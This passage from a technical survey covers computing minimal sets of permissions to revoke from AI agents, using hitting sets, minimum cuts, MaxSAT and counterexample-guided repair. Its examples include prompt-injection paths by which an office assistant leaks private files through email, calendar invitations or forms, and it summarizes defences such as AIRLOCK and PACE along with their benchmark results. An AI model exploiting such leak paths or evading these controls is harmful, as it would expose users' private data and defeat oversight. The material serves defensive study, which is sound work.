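The check cannot detect a path that was missing from the list. If an analyser had overlooked {w, f, c}, then {m, e, h} would hit the five sets it did find and look like a fourth minimal correction set. Removing {m, e, h} would lose 54 tasks, the same as removing {e, h, c}, so an administrator comparing lost tasks might well choose it. The assistant would still hold w, f and c, and could leak a private file through a calendar invitation.

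### Three meanings of minimal

A correction set is minimal only in the sense that undoing any one of its removals would make the assistant unsafe again. All three of the assistant's repairs are minimal in this sense, including {m, f}, which blocks the most tasks.

"Minimal" can also mean the fewest removals. By this measure, {m, w} and {m, f} tie with two each, and {e, h, c} comes last with three. Liffiton and Sakallah illustrate the difference with the collection {1, 4} and {2, 3, 4}. The set {1, 2} is a minimal hitting set because dropping either member would leave one of the two sets unhit, but {4} hits both with one member.

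The third meaning is the least loss, which for the assistant means the fewest lost tasks. This favours {e, h, c}. In constraint solving, the MaxSAT problem is to find the set of soft constraints with the smallest total weight to give up. *Relaxation search* (2014) distinguishes this from the MCS problem, where the set need only be minimal.

An administrator who wants the fewest removals or the least loss can still search only the minimal correction sets. Any other correction set contains a minimal one, which removes fewer permissions and loses no more tasks, since restoring a permission never makes a task impossible. Finding the best set by either measure can be hard when there are many permissions.

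A set's loss can differ from the sum of its members' losses. Removing m alone blocks 50 tasks and removing e alone blocks 40, but removing both blocks only 50, because every task that needs e also needs m.

Counting tasks treats them all as equally valuable, but the supplier forms may matter more than the rest. {e, h, c} loses the four forms, while {m, w} keeps them but loses 21 other tasks that {e, h, c} would keep. The administrator should prefer {m, w} only if a form is worth more than 21 ÷ 4 = 5.25 of those other tasks. In this example, people could therefore disagree a fair amount about what the forms are worth without changing the ranking.

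### A maximal safe set can still hold too much

Removing a minimal correction set leaves a maximal safe set of permissions, which is safe but would become unsafe if any removed permission were restored. Its counterpart in constraint solving is a maximal satisfiable subset. *Hypergraph Neural Networks Accelerate MUS Enumeration* (Ijima and Yawata, 2026) calls such subsets Pareto-optimal, meaning that adding any further constraint requires giving up another.

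This goal differs from least privilege because the repair leaves the agent with as many permissions as the policy allows, whether or not any task needs them. After the administrator removes {m, w}, the assistant still holds f, e, h and c. Of its 29 remaining tasks, 25 are report summaries that need only f and four are forms that need only h, so none of them uses e or c.

Those two leftover permissions are a risk because, with {f, e}, the assistant could still cause the salary leak that its policy doesn't cover. Revoking e and c as well would prevent that leak by email or calendar invitation without preventing any tasks. But {m, w, e, c} isn't a minimal correction set, so an algorithm that returned only minimal correction sets would never output it.

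The repair that loses the fewest tasks has a similar flaw. Once e, h and c are removed, the assistant can still read the inbox, though none of its remaining tasks require this, so an outsider could still send it misleading text. Removing m too would lose no further tasks.

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats unnecessary high-risk tools as a danger in themselves, because an attacker may use them in ways the designers didn't foresee. To address this, an administrator can remove every permission that no remaining task uses. Finding the smallest set of permissions that a given task needs is a separate problem.

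### Finding one repair by restoring permissions

A simple algorithm finds a minimal correction set by testing whether given sets of permissions are safe, for example by computing their closures. It doesn't need a list of the unsafe sets.

1. Start with no permissions.
2. Restore one permission and test whether the agent is still safe.
3. If it is, keep the permission. Otherwise, take it away again.
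4. Repeat until every permission has had one turn. The rejected permissions form a minimal correction set.

For the assistant, this takes six tests. No permission needs a second test, because the set of restored permissions only grows, and if adding a permission made a smaller set unsafe, adding it to a larger one would too. Marques-Silva, Janota and Belov, in *Minimal Sets over Monotone Predicates in Boolean Formulae*, show that finding a minimal correction subset (MCS), finding a minimal unsatisfiable subset (MUS) and several other problems share this one-way property, so the same algorithms can solve them all.

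Ijima and Yawata call this operation "grow". The result depends on the order in which the administrator restores the permissions.

| Order of restoring | Kept | Rejected | Tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| m, w, f, e, h, c | m, w, f | e, h, c | 54 |
| e, h, c, f, m, w | e, h, c, f | m, w | 71 |
| e, h, c, w, m, f | e, h, c, w | m, f | 81 |

In the top row, the algorithm adds m early, so it rejects every channel. In the other two rows, it adds the channels early, so it rejects m. It then keeps whichever of w and f comes first and rejects the other.

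Of the 720 possible orders, 216 lead to {e, h, c}, 252 to {m, w} and 252 to {m, f}. A random order would find the cheapest repair 30% of the time and the most expensive one 35% of the time.

A sensible refinement is to restore the most used permissions first. The number of tasks that need each one is 50 for m, 40 for e, 31 for f, 21 for w, 10 for c and four for h. In that order, the algorithm keeps m, rejects e, keeps f and w, and rejects c and h. This repair loses the fewest tasks, but the refinement doesn't always work. If the assistant had 40 supplier forms a week instead of four, the algorithm would still restore m first and end up rejecting the channels, which would lose 90 tasks. Removing {m, w} instead would lose only 71.

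The opposite operation, "shrink", finds one minimal unsafe set. It starts with all the permissions and deletes them one at a time, restoring any whose deletion makes the rest safe. If it tries them in the order m, w, f, e, h, c, it ends with {w, f, c}. The administrator could see from this set which combination is causing the trouble, but not from a plain verdict of "unsafe".

There is some evidence that showing a language model a minimal conflicting set helps it make the repair. Sarkar (2026), in *From Errors to Proofs*, had two language models translate problems such as rosters and timetables into constraints for a solver. When the constraints conflicted, one version of the system gave the model a minimal conflicting set, and another gave it only the solver's message. On problems with no solution, the weaker model invented a solution 79% of the time after seeing only the message and 7%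 of the time after seeing the conflicting set. The stronger model never invented one in either version. The benchmark had only 14 unsolvable problems, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the gap is large.

### An established use: faults in computer networks

Network engineers face a similar problem when router settings conflict with what the network should do. *Localizing Router Configuration Errors Using Minimal Correction Sets* (Gember-Jacobson, Shrestha and Sun, 2022) presents CEL, a program that finds the settings that cause the conflict. Its hard constraints include the network's requirements, such as which departments must be able to reach each other, and the fixed logic of the routers, while the settings are soft constraints.

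Rules that describe how the system works should be hard constraints, which the solver cannot drop. In one small example, a filter on a router blocks traffic that should get through. Dropping the constraint for the filter would resolve the conflict, but so would dropping a rule about how routers forward traffic, which no engineer can change. CEL avoids the second answer by starting the grow algorithm with all the hard constraints in place. A permission repair needs the same precaution. Otherwise, the solver might drop the rule that outsiders' text, private data and a channel together allow a leak, which would leave the assistant just as unsafe.

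Gember-Jacobson and colleagues also sped up the algorithm by restoring settings in batches. CEL keeps a whole batch after a single test if it causes no conflict, and otherwise splits the batch in half and tries again. Because most settings usually cause no conflict, this made finding one correction set about 100 times faster.

CEL found real faults in two university networks. In one, a filter was missing from two groups of devices that only trusted sources should have been able to reach. In a separate test, the researchers planted errors in the same networks. Of these errors, 75% had more than 20 minimal correction sets and 45% had more than 100, which is too many for an engineer to inspect comfortably.

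They therefore ranked the sets by size. When CEL used only the smallest sets, it found every planted error in 60% of cases and flagged only real errors in 40%. When it used every set it could compute in ten minutes, it found all the errors in 75% of cases, but in most cases fewer than 6% of the settings it flagged were wrong. Size was a useful guide when there was no better way to compare the sets.

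It was a poor guide when the planted error was an unnecessary filter. CEL tended to identify a connection as the error instead, because switching off the connection would also satisfy the requirement that the filter had broken, though it would probably have broken other requirements. The office assistant has the same problem, because the smallest repairs remove m, which half the tasks depend on.

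The number of correction sets also depends on what counts as one removable item. Liffiton and Sakallah tested large problems in which a program had translated each constraint into many small clauses. When they treated every clause as removable, there were often thousands of minimal correction sets. When they grouped the clauses by the constraint they came from, there were between two and nine. An administrator who listed a separate email permission for every recipient could similarly expect a very large number of correction sets.

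Gu, Feng and colleagues (2026) object in *Astragalus* that CEL scales poorly, since even a network of 45 devices can require 7,900 constraints, and that it locates errors without repairing them. Their program copies settings from similar devices and tests whether each change helps. It repaired 97.5% of the faults they planted in a real network. The objection about scale could apply to an agent with very complicated rules. The objection about repair is weaker for permissions, because a correction set lists exactly what an administrator should revoke, whereas an engineer who finds a faulty line in a router's settings must still work out what to write instead.

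## How hard is it to compute the cheapest set of changes?

The office assistant has three minimal correction sets, few enough to compare by hand. An agent with 20 separate unsafe pairs of permissions would have 2²⁰, or about a million, because the administrator could revoke either member of each pair. The cheapest would still be easy to find if no task used permissions from two different pairs, because the administrator could keep the more useful member of each. The difficulty depends more on how the unsafe sets overlap than on the number of possible repairs.

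### When a maximum flow gives the answer

Some repair problems reduce to finding a minimum cut. An attack can be modeled as a route through a network, where each point is what the attacker has obtained so far and each link is a permission that lets the attacker obtain more. A cut is a set of links whose removal leaves no route from the start to the harm, and a minimum cut is the cheapest such set.

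The assistant fits this picture. The cost of each link is the number of weekly tasks that need the permission.

| From | To | Permission | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Instruction planted | w | 21 |
| Instruction planted | Instruction planted and data read | f | 31 |
| Start | Instruction planted and data read | m | 50 |
| Instruction planted and data read | Leak | e | 40 |
| Instruction planted and data read | Leak | h | 4 |
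| Instruction planted and data read | Leak | c | 10 |

There are six routes from the start to the leak, and they match the six minimal unsafe sets.

An algorithm finds the minimum cut by treating each cost as the capacity of a pipe and pushing as much flow as it can from start to leak. Here it can send 40 units through m and e, 10 through m and c, and four through w, f and h, or 54 in total. Any cut must interrupt all 54 units, and cutting a link costs at least as much as the flow it carries, so no cut can cost less than 54. Removing e, h and c costs 54, so it is the cheapest repair. Ford and Fulkerson proved in 1956 that the largest flow always equals the cost of the cheapest cut, and computers can find both quickly even in large networks.

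The assistant's leak needs three things at once, but that doesn't by itself make the problem hard, because the three can be laid end to end along a route. The method also works here because each permission appears on only one link and no task needs two permissions from the same repair, so the link costs add up to the right total. Many real agents probably lack one or both of these features.

### When one revocation cuts many links

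A second invented agent handles a company's accounts. It can add a supplier, approve an invoice and release a payment, and the policy treats any two of these permissions as unsafe together, so the administrator must revoke two of the three. No network that shows each permission on a single link has exactly these three pairs as its routes. The administrator could draw a separate route for each pair, but then every permission would appear on two links. An ordinary minimum cut would count those two links separately and cut one link on each route, which could easily revoke all three permissions.

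In the minimum label cut problem, each link carries a label, and removing a label removes every link that carries it. Any hitting-set problem can be written as a label cut problem with one route for each set. Finding the smallest hitting set is NP-hard, even when every set is a pair. *Minimum Label s-t Cut has Large Integrality Gaps* (2019) recounts that researchers used this connection to prove that label cut is NP-hard too. A fast algorithm for every case of an NP-hard problem would also give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems that have no known ones, and would prove that P = NP.

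*Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (Jha, Sheyner and Wing, 2002) addresses this problem for computer networks. Each link in an attack graph is labelled with an attack, such as exploiting a flaw in a login program. The same attack can label many links, and fixing the flaw removes them all. A set of attacks is critical if removing it leaves the intruder no route to the goal.

Jha and colleagues proved that finding the smallest critical set is equivalent to the minimum hitting set problem, with the sets given as a graph. In their small example, with two target computers and four types of attack, three of the four types are each essential to the intruder, so blocking any one of those three is enough. Adding two computers and four types of attack produced a graph with 5,948 nodes and 68,364 links, which is too large to solve by inspection.

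They also distinguish attacks from the measures that stop them, since one software upgrade may remove several attacks. They first look for a small critical set of attacks, then for a small set of measures that removes it. Splitting the problem this way can miss the best answer. For example, the smallest critical set might contain two attacks that need separate measures, while a single upgrade would remove another critical set of three attacks.

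Checking a proposed repair is much easier than finding the best one. Jha and colleagues check a repair by deleting the affected links from the graph and testing whether the intruder can still reach the goal, which takes time proportional to the size of the graph. For an agent, it is enough to compute the closure of the remaining permissions once.

An administrator can also easily check whether a given set is minimally unsafe. For {w, f, e}, this takes four closure computations. The closure of the whole set must contain the leak, and the closures of {f, e}, {w, e} and {w, f} must not. A set of *k* permissions takes *k* + 1 computations, each of them fast.

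This check has a fast algorithm, so Spera's claim that it is coNP-complete, which would make it about as hard as the NP-hard problems above, cannot be true unless P = NP. Spera's proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a given set is a minimal hitting set, which Spera takes to be coNP-complete. That problem is also easy, because one can remove each member in turn and see whether the rest still hits everything.

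Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can take a lot of computation because there can be so many of them. If every set of ten permissions out of an agent's 20 was unsafe, but every smaller set was safe, there would be 184,756 minimal unsafe sets.

### Charging for tasks instead of permissions

Jha and colleagues counted attacks but did not consider the cost of removing each one. In *Efficient Minimum-Cost Network Hardening via Exploit Dependency Graphs* (2003), Noel, Jajodia and colleagues looked for the cheapest set of changes to a network's initial conditions, such as which services are running. An administrator controls these conditions directly, whereas an intruder may get around a measure that blocks only an intermediate step. An agent's permissions are initial conditions in this sense, while the presence of private data in its working memory results from them.

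The assistant's leak can be written as a formula over its permissions, where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not":

leak = (m ∨ (w ∧ f)) ∧ (e ∨ h ∨ c)

Negating the formula and multiplying it out gives the conditions for safety:

no leak = (¬m ∧ ¬w) ∨ (¬m ∧ ¬f) ∨ (¬e ∧ ¬h ∧ ¬c)

The expanded formula's three terms are the three minimal correction sets, and the administrator can assign a weight to each. But for the agent with 20 separate unsafe pairs, the formula would have about a million terms.

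As with m and e earlier, adding up the tasks lost by removing each permission separately can overstate the total loss. Suppose 30 of the assistant's 40 email tasks also needed to send a calendar invitation. Then 40 tasks a week would need c instead of 10, and the separate losses for e, h and c would add up to 40 + 4 + 40 = 84. The minimum cut would then be {m, w}, at 71. But the sum of 84 counts the 30 overlapping tasks twice. Removing e, h and c would block only 54 tasks, so with {m, w} the administrator would lose 17 more tasks a week than necessary.

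A weighted MaxSAT encoding avoids double counting by attaching the weights to tasks. Each permission has a variable that is true if the assistant keeps it, and each type of task has a variable that is true if the assistant can still do it. The hard clauses are the assistant's seven rules and the ban on a leak, as before, plus clauses that encode which permissions each task needs. Each soft clause is satisfied if one type of task remains possible, and its weight is the weekly count of that task.

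| Soft clause | Weight | Hard clauses for the task |
|---|---|---|
| T₁, answer an email | 40 | T₁ → m, T₁ → e |
| T₂, arrange a meeting | 10 | T₂ → m, T₂ → c |
| T₃, summarise a report | 25 | T₃ → f |
| T₄, look something up | 15 | T₄ → w |
| T₅, compare figures | 6 | T₅ → w, T₅ → f |
| T₆, submit a form | 4 | T₆ → h |

If the solver revokes both m and e, T₁ becomes false and adds 40 to the total only once, even though the task loses two permissions. The best solution gives up T₁, T₂ and T₆, for a total of 54. With this encoding, the administrator also doesn't have to list the unsafe sets, because the solver works from the rules.

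The encoding doesn't yet determine whether to keep m once the email and meeting tasks are dropped. Adding a soft clause of weight 0.1 for revoking each permission fixes this. All six clauses together weigh less than one task, so they can't change which tasks are kept, but they make the solver revoke every permission that no remaining task needs. The assistant then keeps only w and f.

MaxSAT is NP-hard, so a solver may take exponential time in the worst case. This is unlikely to matter for an agent with a few dozen permissions, but it could matter for a large system with many agents or for a repair needed within a fraction of a second.

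### The greedy method and its guarantee

A greedy algorithm is fast but isn't guaranteed to find the best answer. It repeatedly removes the permission that closes the most remaining unsafe sets per task lost. For the assistant, it first removes h, which closes two sets and loses four tasks. It then removes c, which closes two more and loses ten, and finally e, which closes the last two and loses 40. This repair loses the fewest tasks possible, but the algorithm only narrowly found it. At the third step, removing w would have lost 21 tasks to close one set, compared with 20 per set for e.

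If only 19 tasks needed w, the algorithm would remove w third. It would still have to remove e to close {m, e}, which would make removing w unnecessary. A simple safeguard is to try restoring each removed permission at the end and leave it restored if the agent is still safe, which in this case would restore w.

The greedy method has a known worst case. Let *d* be the largest number of unsafe sets that any one permission belongs to. The greedy repair never costs more than H(*d*) times the cheapest one, where

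H(*d*) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*d*

For the assistant, *d* is 3, so the greedy repair costs at most 1.83 times the minimum. This bound, H(*d*), grows roughly as the natural logarithm of *d* and is about 7.5 when *d* is 1,000. No fast algorithm can guarantee a substantially better ratio for every hitting-set problem unless P = NP. The guarantee assumes that the total cost is the sum of the costs of the individual removals, so it may not hold when cost is measured in lost tasks.

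The bound is also weak when a graph represents a very large number of sets. Jha and colleagues show that a small attack graph over 20 attacks can encode more than a million sets, with each attack in about half of them. The bound is then about 13.7 times the minimum, which is of little use when there are only 20 attacks to remove.

General label cuts have even worse guarantees. The algorithm in *Approximating the Weighted Minimum Label s-t Cut Problem* (2020) has an approximation ratio that grows as *n*^(2/3), where *n* is the number of points in the network. For 1,000 points, that is 100, ignoring a constant factor. The same paper cites a proof that growth faster than any power of log *n* is unavoidable. *The Landscape of Minimum Label Cut (Hedge Connectivity) Problem* (2019) shows that the difficulty extends to networks where a link can carry several labels. These are worst-case results,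 and a greedy repair for an actual agent may be much closer to the best one.

The greedy bound for hitting sets relies on diminishing returns, or submodularity. Removing a permission later never closes more additional unsafe sets than removing it first. Spera claims that closure has the same property when an agent gains capabilities, and concludes that greedily adding capabilities achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible gain.

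Spera's own three-capability example disproves this. With the single rule {*a*, *b*} → {*z*} and an empty starting set, adding *a* alone enlarges the closure by one, and so does adding *b* alone. Adding both enlarges it by three, because together they produce *z*. So the second capability adds two when the first is already present, but only one by itself, which is the opposite of diminishing returns. Spera's proof treats closure size as if it were the rank of a matroid, which does have diminishing returns.

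Without that property, the greedy method loses its guarantee. Suppose *a* and *b* jointly unlock 100 further capabilities, while *c* and *d* each unlock one further capability alone. With two additions allowed, the greedy method picks *c* and *d* and gains four capabilities, including *c* and *d* themselves, while picking *a* and *b* would have gained 102. A defender using this method to estimate the worst that two extra permissions could do would badly underestimate it.

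### Cutting off a fault while agents are running

*AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, November 2026) applies a minimum cut to agents that are already running. It addresses cases where one agent in a team produces a faulty output, perhaps because of a prompt injection, and other agents read it before anything raises an alarm. By then it is too late to stop only the first agent, and stopping the whole team would destroy unaffected work.

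Airlock runs on a system that records what each agent has read. After an alert, it traces the faulty output forward to find every tainted agent, and builds a graph of the running agents, their pending messages and the external actions they could take next. Its switches can, for example, pause a task, hold a message or revoke a credential. Each switch *a* removes a set of links *R*(*a*) from the graph, and *c*(*a*) is an estimate of the healthy work the switch would stop. Airlock looks for the set of switches that leaves no route from a tainted agent to a protected action and has the lowest estimated loss of healthy work.

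Timing complicates the choice, because a switch is useless if it acts after the harm. Airlock therefore credits each switch only with the links it can cut in time:

*R̂*(*a*) = {links *e* in *R*(*a*) : *t* + *β* + *L*(*a*) < *d*(*e*)}

Here *t* is the current time, *β* is the time allowed for planning, *L*(*a*) is the delay before the switch takes effect, and *d*(*e*) is the earliest time the link could carry harm. By default, *β* is 50 milliseconds and *L* is 400 milliseconds, so a switch is not counted as stopping an action due within 450 milliseconds.

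Zhan and colleagues show that this is a label cut problem and therefore NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set of changes whose total weight is less than about ln *n* times the minimum, even if every switch has the same weight.

The optimum is easy to compute when the switches at each agent are nested. For example, pausing an agent's task stops everything the agent would send, holding its external actions stops some of those things, and revoking its permission for one kind of action stops fewer still. Airlock can represent these switches as links in series, with the broadest nearest the agent, so that cutting one link stops everything beyond it. Each switch then sits on a single link, and one maximum-flow computation finds the exact optimum. This also works if no two switches affect the same link.

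A credential shared by several agents is an exception, because revoking it cuts links in several places. Airlock handles up to 12 such exceptions by trying every combination, which takes at most 2¹², or 4,096, flow computations. If there are more, it uses a general optimisation program. An administrator could use the same approach for permissions, and could make repairs easier to compute by giving each agent its own credentials.

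Agents keep working while Airlock computes the cut. If the cut might come too late, Airlock first holds a wider area, then releases the unneeded holds only after every site confirms that the cut is in force. A simpler mode, full quarantine, pauses every tainted agent without optimising anything.

The researchers compared both modes with the controls in Google's A2A, a protocol that lets agents work together, and LangGraph, a framework for building agents. The table covers runs with faulty content.

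| Control | Runs with no harmful action after the alert | Median healthy work kept without redoing it |
|---|---|---|
| A2A, cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A, cancel every agent | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| LangGraph, roll back and rerun | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock, minimum cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

They also ran 161 trials in a real four-room smart home, where language models controlled the lamps and posted announcements. After the alert, neither full quarantine nor the cut let through any harmful action. When the fault began with the main planning agent, the assistant answered none of the users' six questions under full quarantine and five correctly under the cut.

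Tracing the fault seems to account for more of Airlock's advantage than exact optimisation does. In 54 runs on the main testbed, a greedy choice of switches also prevented every harmful action and kept as much work at the median as exact optimisation did. The difference between the cut and full quarantine was not statistically significant in those runs. In ten runs where faults spread aggressively, the cut kept all the healthy work, while full quarantine kept 54%. Zhan and colleagues attribute that gain to the finer set of switches as a whole. Deadlines mattered only under long delays. With a four-second control delay, a version that ignored deadlines failed to prevent harm in one of 12 runs.

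The estimates of how much work each revocation would lose are a weaker point. Airlock's estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.13 with the computing work actually lost, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In an offline check, a different estimation method raised this to 0.7. An exact optimum based on bad estimates may be no better than a rough answer, and the same applies when an administrator guesses how often each task occurs.

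The cut also prevents only the outcomes that someone has marked as harmful. In another test, a smart-home assistant had already taken in a corrupted schedule when the alert came. Airlock revoked its permission to control the lamp but let it keep answering users, because the researchers had classified replies as needing no protection. The assistant then gave about 33 answers per run that relied on the corrupted schedule, and no correct ones.

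Airlock requires the fault's starting point and up-to-date records, and it assumes that agents don't deliberately evade it. Although the cut takes well under a millisecond to compute in the nested case, the records fell 52 to 91 seconds behind in a stress test with 63 agents spread over 63 simulated sites. Only one of the test's 22 runs avoided harm after the alert.

### When the cheapest cut blocks the call

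*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) computes a minimum cut before every tool call. It keeps a graph of how data has moved between an agent's calls. When the agent proposes a call that could do harm, PACE searches the graph for routes from untrusted or private data to that call's effect.

PACE cannot undo earlier calls, so it can cut only the links that belong to the proposed one. Every dangerous route ends in the same way, by entering the call through one of its arguments and leaving through its effect. There are therefore only two candidates for the cheapest cut. PACE can block the call, or it can cut every argument that a dangerous route passes through. If blocking costs *B* and cutting those arguments costs *A* in total, the minimum is simply

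min(*B*, *A*)

One search of the graph identifies the affected arguments, so the computation takes time proportional to the graph's size.

Cutting the arguments is rarely possible, however. Suppose an agent reads a web page and then proposes an email that quotes it. PACE could remove the quotation, but the page may also have caused the agent to propose the email. Removing the text counts as a cut only if somebody has certified that the agent would have made the call anyway. PACE assumes by default that nobody can certify this, so the only option left is to block the call. Li and colleagues conclude that an optimal set of changes is therefore not necessarily a useful one.

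In their tests, the cut alone stopped the agent from completing most of its tasks. They ran parts of PACE separately on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks with planted instructions, using the language model Qwen-3.8-27B. With no defence, attacks succeeded 37.4% of the time and the agent completed 76.8% of its tasks. With the cut alone, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 13.6% of its tasks. On AgentDyn, another benchmark, the cut alone reduced completed tasks from 66.7% to none.

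PACE recovers much of the lost work through a second check. This check compares the effects of each call with what the user authorised and can restore a call that the cut would block. On AgentDojo, the cut and the check together stopped every attack and completed 65.2% of tasks. The check alone also stopped every attack and completed 64.6%, so the cut added little there. Restoring a call reopens the route that the cut had closed, so safety then depends on the check being right.

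An administrator who sets permissions in advance has more choices than PACE does, because the administrator can still cut earlier links. But the administrator's repair is still the cheapest only among the available changes. On AgentDyn, PACE proposed a cut for 5,842 of 6,647 calls but never carried one out by editing the call's arguments.

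## How can permissions be repaired when the unsafe paths cannot all be listed?

Even an agent with 20 permissions can have more minimal unsafe sets than is practical to list, and the number can be much larger when permissions depend on recipients or file names. A program can find a repair without the whole list because closing one unsafe path often closes others. It can search for one open path at a time, revise the repair to close it, and stop when no unsafe path remains open.

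### Proposing and checking

Counterexample-guided repair alternates between a proposer, which suggests a policy, and a checker, which looks for a fault in it.

1. The proposer suggests a policy that satisfies every constraint collected so far. At first there are none.
2. The checker searches for a sequence of calls that the policy permits and that ends in a forbidden outcome.
3. If the checker finds one, it adds a constraint that rules the sequence out, and the proposer tries again.
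4. If no such sequence exists, the loop stops.

When an administrator can only remove whole permissions, each constraint requires the next policy to remove at least one permission that the unsafe sequence used. The checker should first shrink the set of permissions in the sequence to a minimal unsafe set. Suppose the office assistant looks up a web page (w), reads the inbox (m) and sends an email (e). The constraint "remove w, m or e" would let the proposer remove w, which would leave the path open. After shrinking, the constraint is "remove m or e".

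A proposer that only obeys the constraints could remove far more than necessary. The implicit hitting-set method prevents this by always proposing the smallest set of removals that satisfies them. *Algorithms for Implicit Hitting Set Problems* (Chandrasekaran, Karp and colleagues, 2011) defines the general problem, in which an oracle replaces an explicit list of the sets to hit. The oracle takes a proposed set and either confirms that it hits every set or returns one that it misses. For the assistant, the closure computation and the shrink operation can together serve as the oracle.

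In this example run, the cost of a repair is the number of weekly tasks it blocks.

| Round | Cheapest removals that hit every known set | Tasks lost | Unsafe set the checker returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | {m, e} |
| 2 | e | 40 | {m, h} |
| 3 | e, h | 44 | {m, c} |
| 4 | m | 50 | {w, f, e} |
| 5 | m, e | 50 | {w, f, h} |
| 6 | e, h, c | 54 | none |

In round 4, removing m becomes a lower-weight repair than removing all three channels. Removing e as well in round 5 adds no weight. In round 6, {e, h, c} ties with {m, e, h}. If the proposer had chosen {m, e, h}, the checker would have returned {w, f, c}, and the loop would have needed another round.

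The final repair is optimal even though the run never found the unsafe set {w, f, c}. Any safe repair has to hit every unsafe set, including the five already found, so it can't be better than the best repair that hits those five. Once that repair passes the checker, it is known to be safe and therefore optimal.

With luck, the three counterexamples {m, e}, {m, c} and {w, f, h} would have been enough. Hitting the first two requires removing either m or both e and c, and either choice loses 50 tasks. Hitting the third loses at least four more. These three sets are also the routes that carried the maximum flow in the minimum-cut calculation. Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that the method's speed in practice depends on which missed set the oracle returns.

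Constraint solvers already commonly use this method. *IGMaxHS* (2024) describes how MaxHS, a solver for weighted MaxSAT, uses the same loop. An administrator who gives such a solver the task-based encoding may therefore be unknowingly using implicit hitting sets.

### When the loop stops

Each counterexample is new, because the current proposal includes at least one permission from every earlier counterexample but none from this one. A finite list of permissions has finitely many subsets, so the loop must stop. However, it can take exponentially many rounds in the worst case, and finding an optimal proposal in each round is NP-hard.

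The argument fails if policies can vary without limit. If each constraint bans only the email address in the latest counterexample, the checker could keep returning new addresses forever. To make progress, each constraint has to rule out a whole class of calls, such as email to anyone outside the organisation.

An administrator can also stop early and know how far the repair might be from optimal. The smallest task loss of any hitting set for the known conflicts is a lower bound on the optimal loss, and the loss from any repair that passes the checker is an upper bound. For example, an administrator who already knew that {m, w} was safe could stop after round 5. That repair loses 71 tasks and the lower bound is 50, so it loses at most 21 more than necessary.

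Rollon, Larrosa and Petrova (2025), in *Anytime Cooperative Implicit Hitting Set Solving*, run two searches in parallel to narrow this gap. One finds the hitting set with the lowest total weight in each round to raise the lower bound. The other accepts any hitting set that weighs less than the best known solution. Such a set is quicker to find and tends to lower the upper bound. The two searches share the conflicts they find. On one satellite-scheduling problem, the combined search had placed the optimum between 245 and 263 when it reached its 30-minute limit. The first search alone had placed it between 234 and 271.

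The proof of optimality assumes that the proposer finds an optimal set. Ihalainen, Vandesande and colleagues (2025) warn in *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* that most implementations use solvers with floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors sometimes lead to wrong answers. Exact solvers avoid this but can be about eight times slower. The researchers also built a version that outputs a proof of its result for another program to check. For permissions, a rounding error could make the repair suboptimal but not unsafe, since the checker still tests the final proposal.

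An error in the checker or its model is more serious. When the loop stops, its answer is safe only for the rules, forbidden outcomes and path lengths that the checker covers. For example, with the two-call search limit discussed earlier, the loop would stop at round 4 with an unsafe repair that removes only m.

### Requests that must still work

A checker that looks only for unsafe paths would accept a policy that denies everything. In the run above, the task counts prevented this by attaching a penalty to each removal. Many proposers, including language models, have no such penalty to minimise, so they also need a second kind of counterexample, a legitimate request that the policy wrongly blocks.

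Together, the two kinds set limits on both sides. Let *L* be the set of requests that the policy must allow, *U* the set that it may allow, and *P* the set that it does allow. A correct policy satisfies

*L* ⊆ *P* ⊆ *U*

The policy is too loose if *P* contains a request outside *U*, and too strict if *P* omits a request in *L*.

Suppose the assistant must still submit supplier forms. The proposer then has to keep h, which rules out {e, h, c}, and the repair that loses the fewest tasks becomes {m, w}, which loses 71. If the assistant must also answer emails, it has to keep both m and e, which are unsafe together. The loop then ends by reporting that no safe policy made of whole permissions can meet both requirements. The administrator must either give up a requirement or divide a permission into narrower ones.

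### Language models as proposers

The best-tested systems of this kind are AutoCedar, CloudFix, RegoMender and TraceFix. In each, a language model proposes a policy or protocol and a conventional program checks it. The first three write or repair ordinary access policies, which control what people and programs can do in an application or a cloud account. TraceFix repairs the protocols that agents use to coordinate. None of the four repairs agents' own tool permissions.

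Language models often fail to write a correct policy in one attempt. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, gave models written requirements for 375 scenarios and asked for policies in Cedar, a language for access rules. GPT-6 Astra wrote valid Cedar in 97.9% of cases but passed every check in only 33.6%. Claude Opus 5 wrote valid Cedar every time and passed every check in 30.7%. In one scenario, finance managers can make payments only in business hours. The invoice must also be approved unless the manager is on the company network. A natural way to write this policy is to give the network exception its own rule, but that also lets managers make payments at night.

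*AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by setting the requirements before the model writes any policy. A reviewer, either a person or another language model, approves small formal statements that each express one requirement. AutoCedar combines these into floors, which are requests the policy must allow, and ceilings, which limit what it may allow. Cedar's analysis tool then checks each proposed policy against the floors and ceilings for all possible requests.

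In the researchers' example, a musician shares an album with band members and a producer, but nobody may download a track under embargo. When they deleted the embargo rule from a correct policy, the analysis tool returned a request in which the producer downloads an embargoed track. AutoCedar passes such a request to the model, along with the failed check and an instruction to tighten the policy. If the policy instead blocks a request in a floor, which is a set of requests it must allow, the instruction is to loosen it. The model can't change the target, so it can't pass the checks by dropping a requirement.

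The earlier argument that the loop must stop doesn't apply here. A hitting-set proposer can't repeat a mistake that a constraint rules out, but a language model can reintroduce an old error while fixing a new one. AutoCedar warns the model when it keeps repeating earlier errors, and by default stops after 20 attempts without returning a policy.

When given the target, AutoCedar found a passing policy for all 221 tasks in the researchers' benchmark. GPT-5.5 needed an average of 1.67 attempts and the smaller Haiku 4.5 needed 2.51. With only one attempt at each of 100 of these tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 85 without seeing the target and 84 when it could see it. Letting it retry with the checker's ordinary messages raised this to 94, and AutoCedar's more specific feedback raised it to 100.

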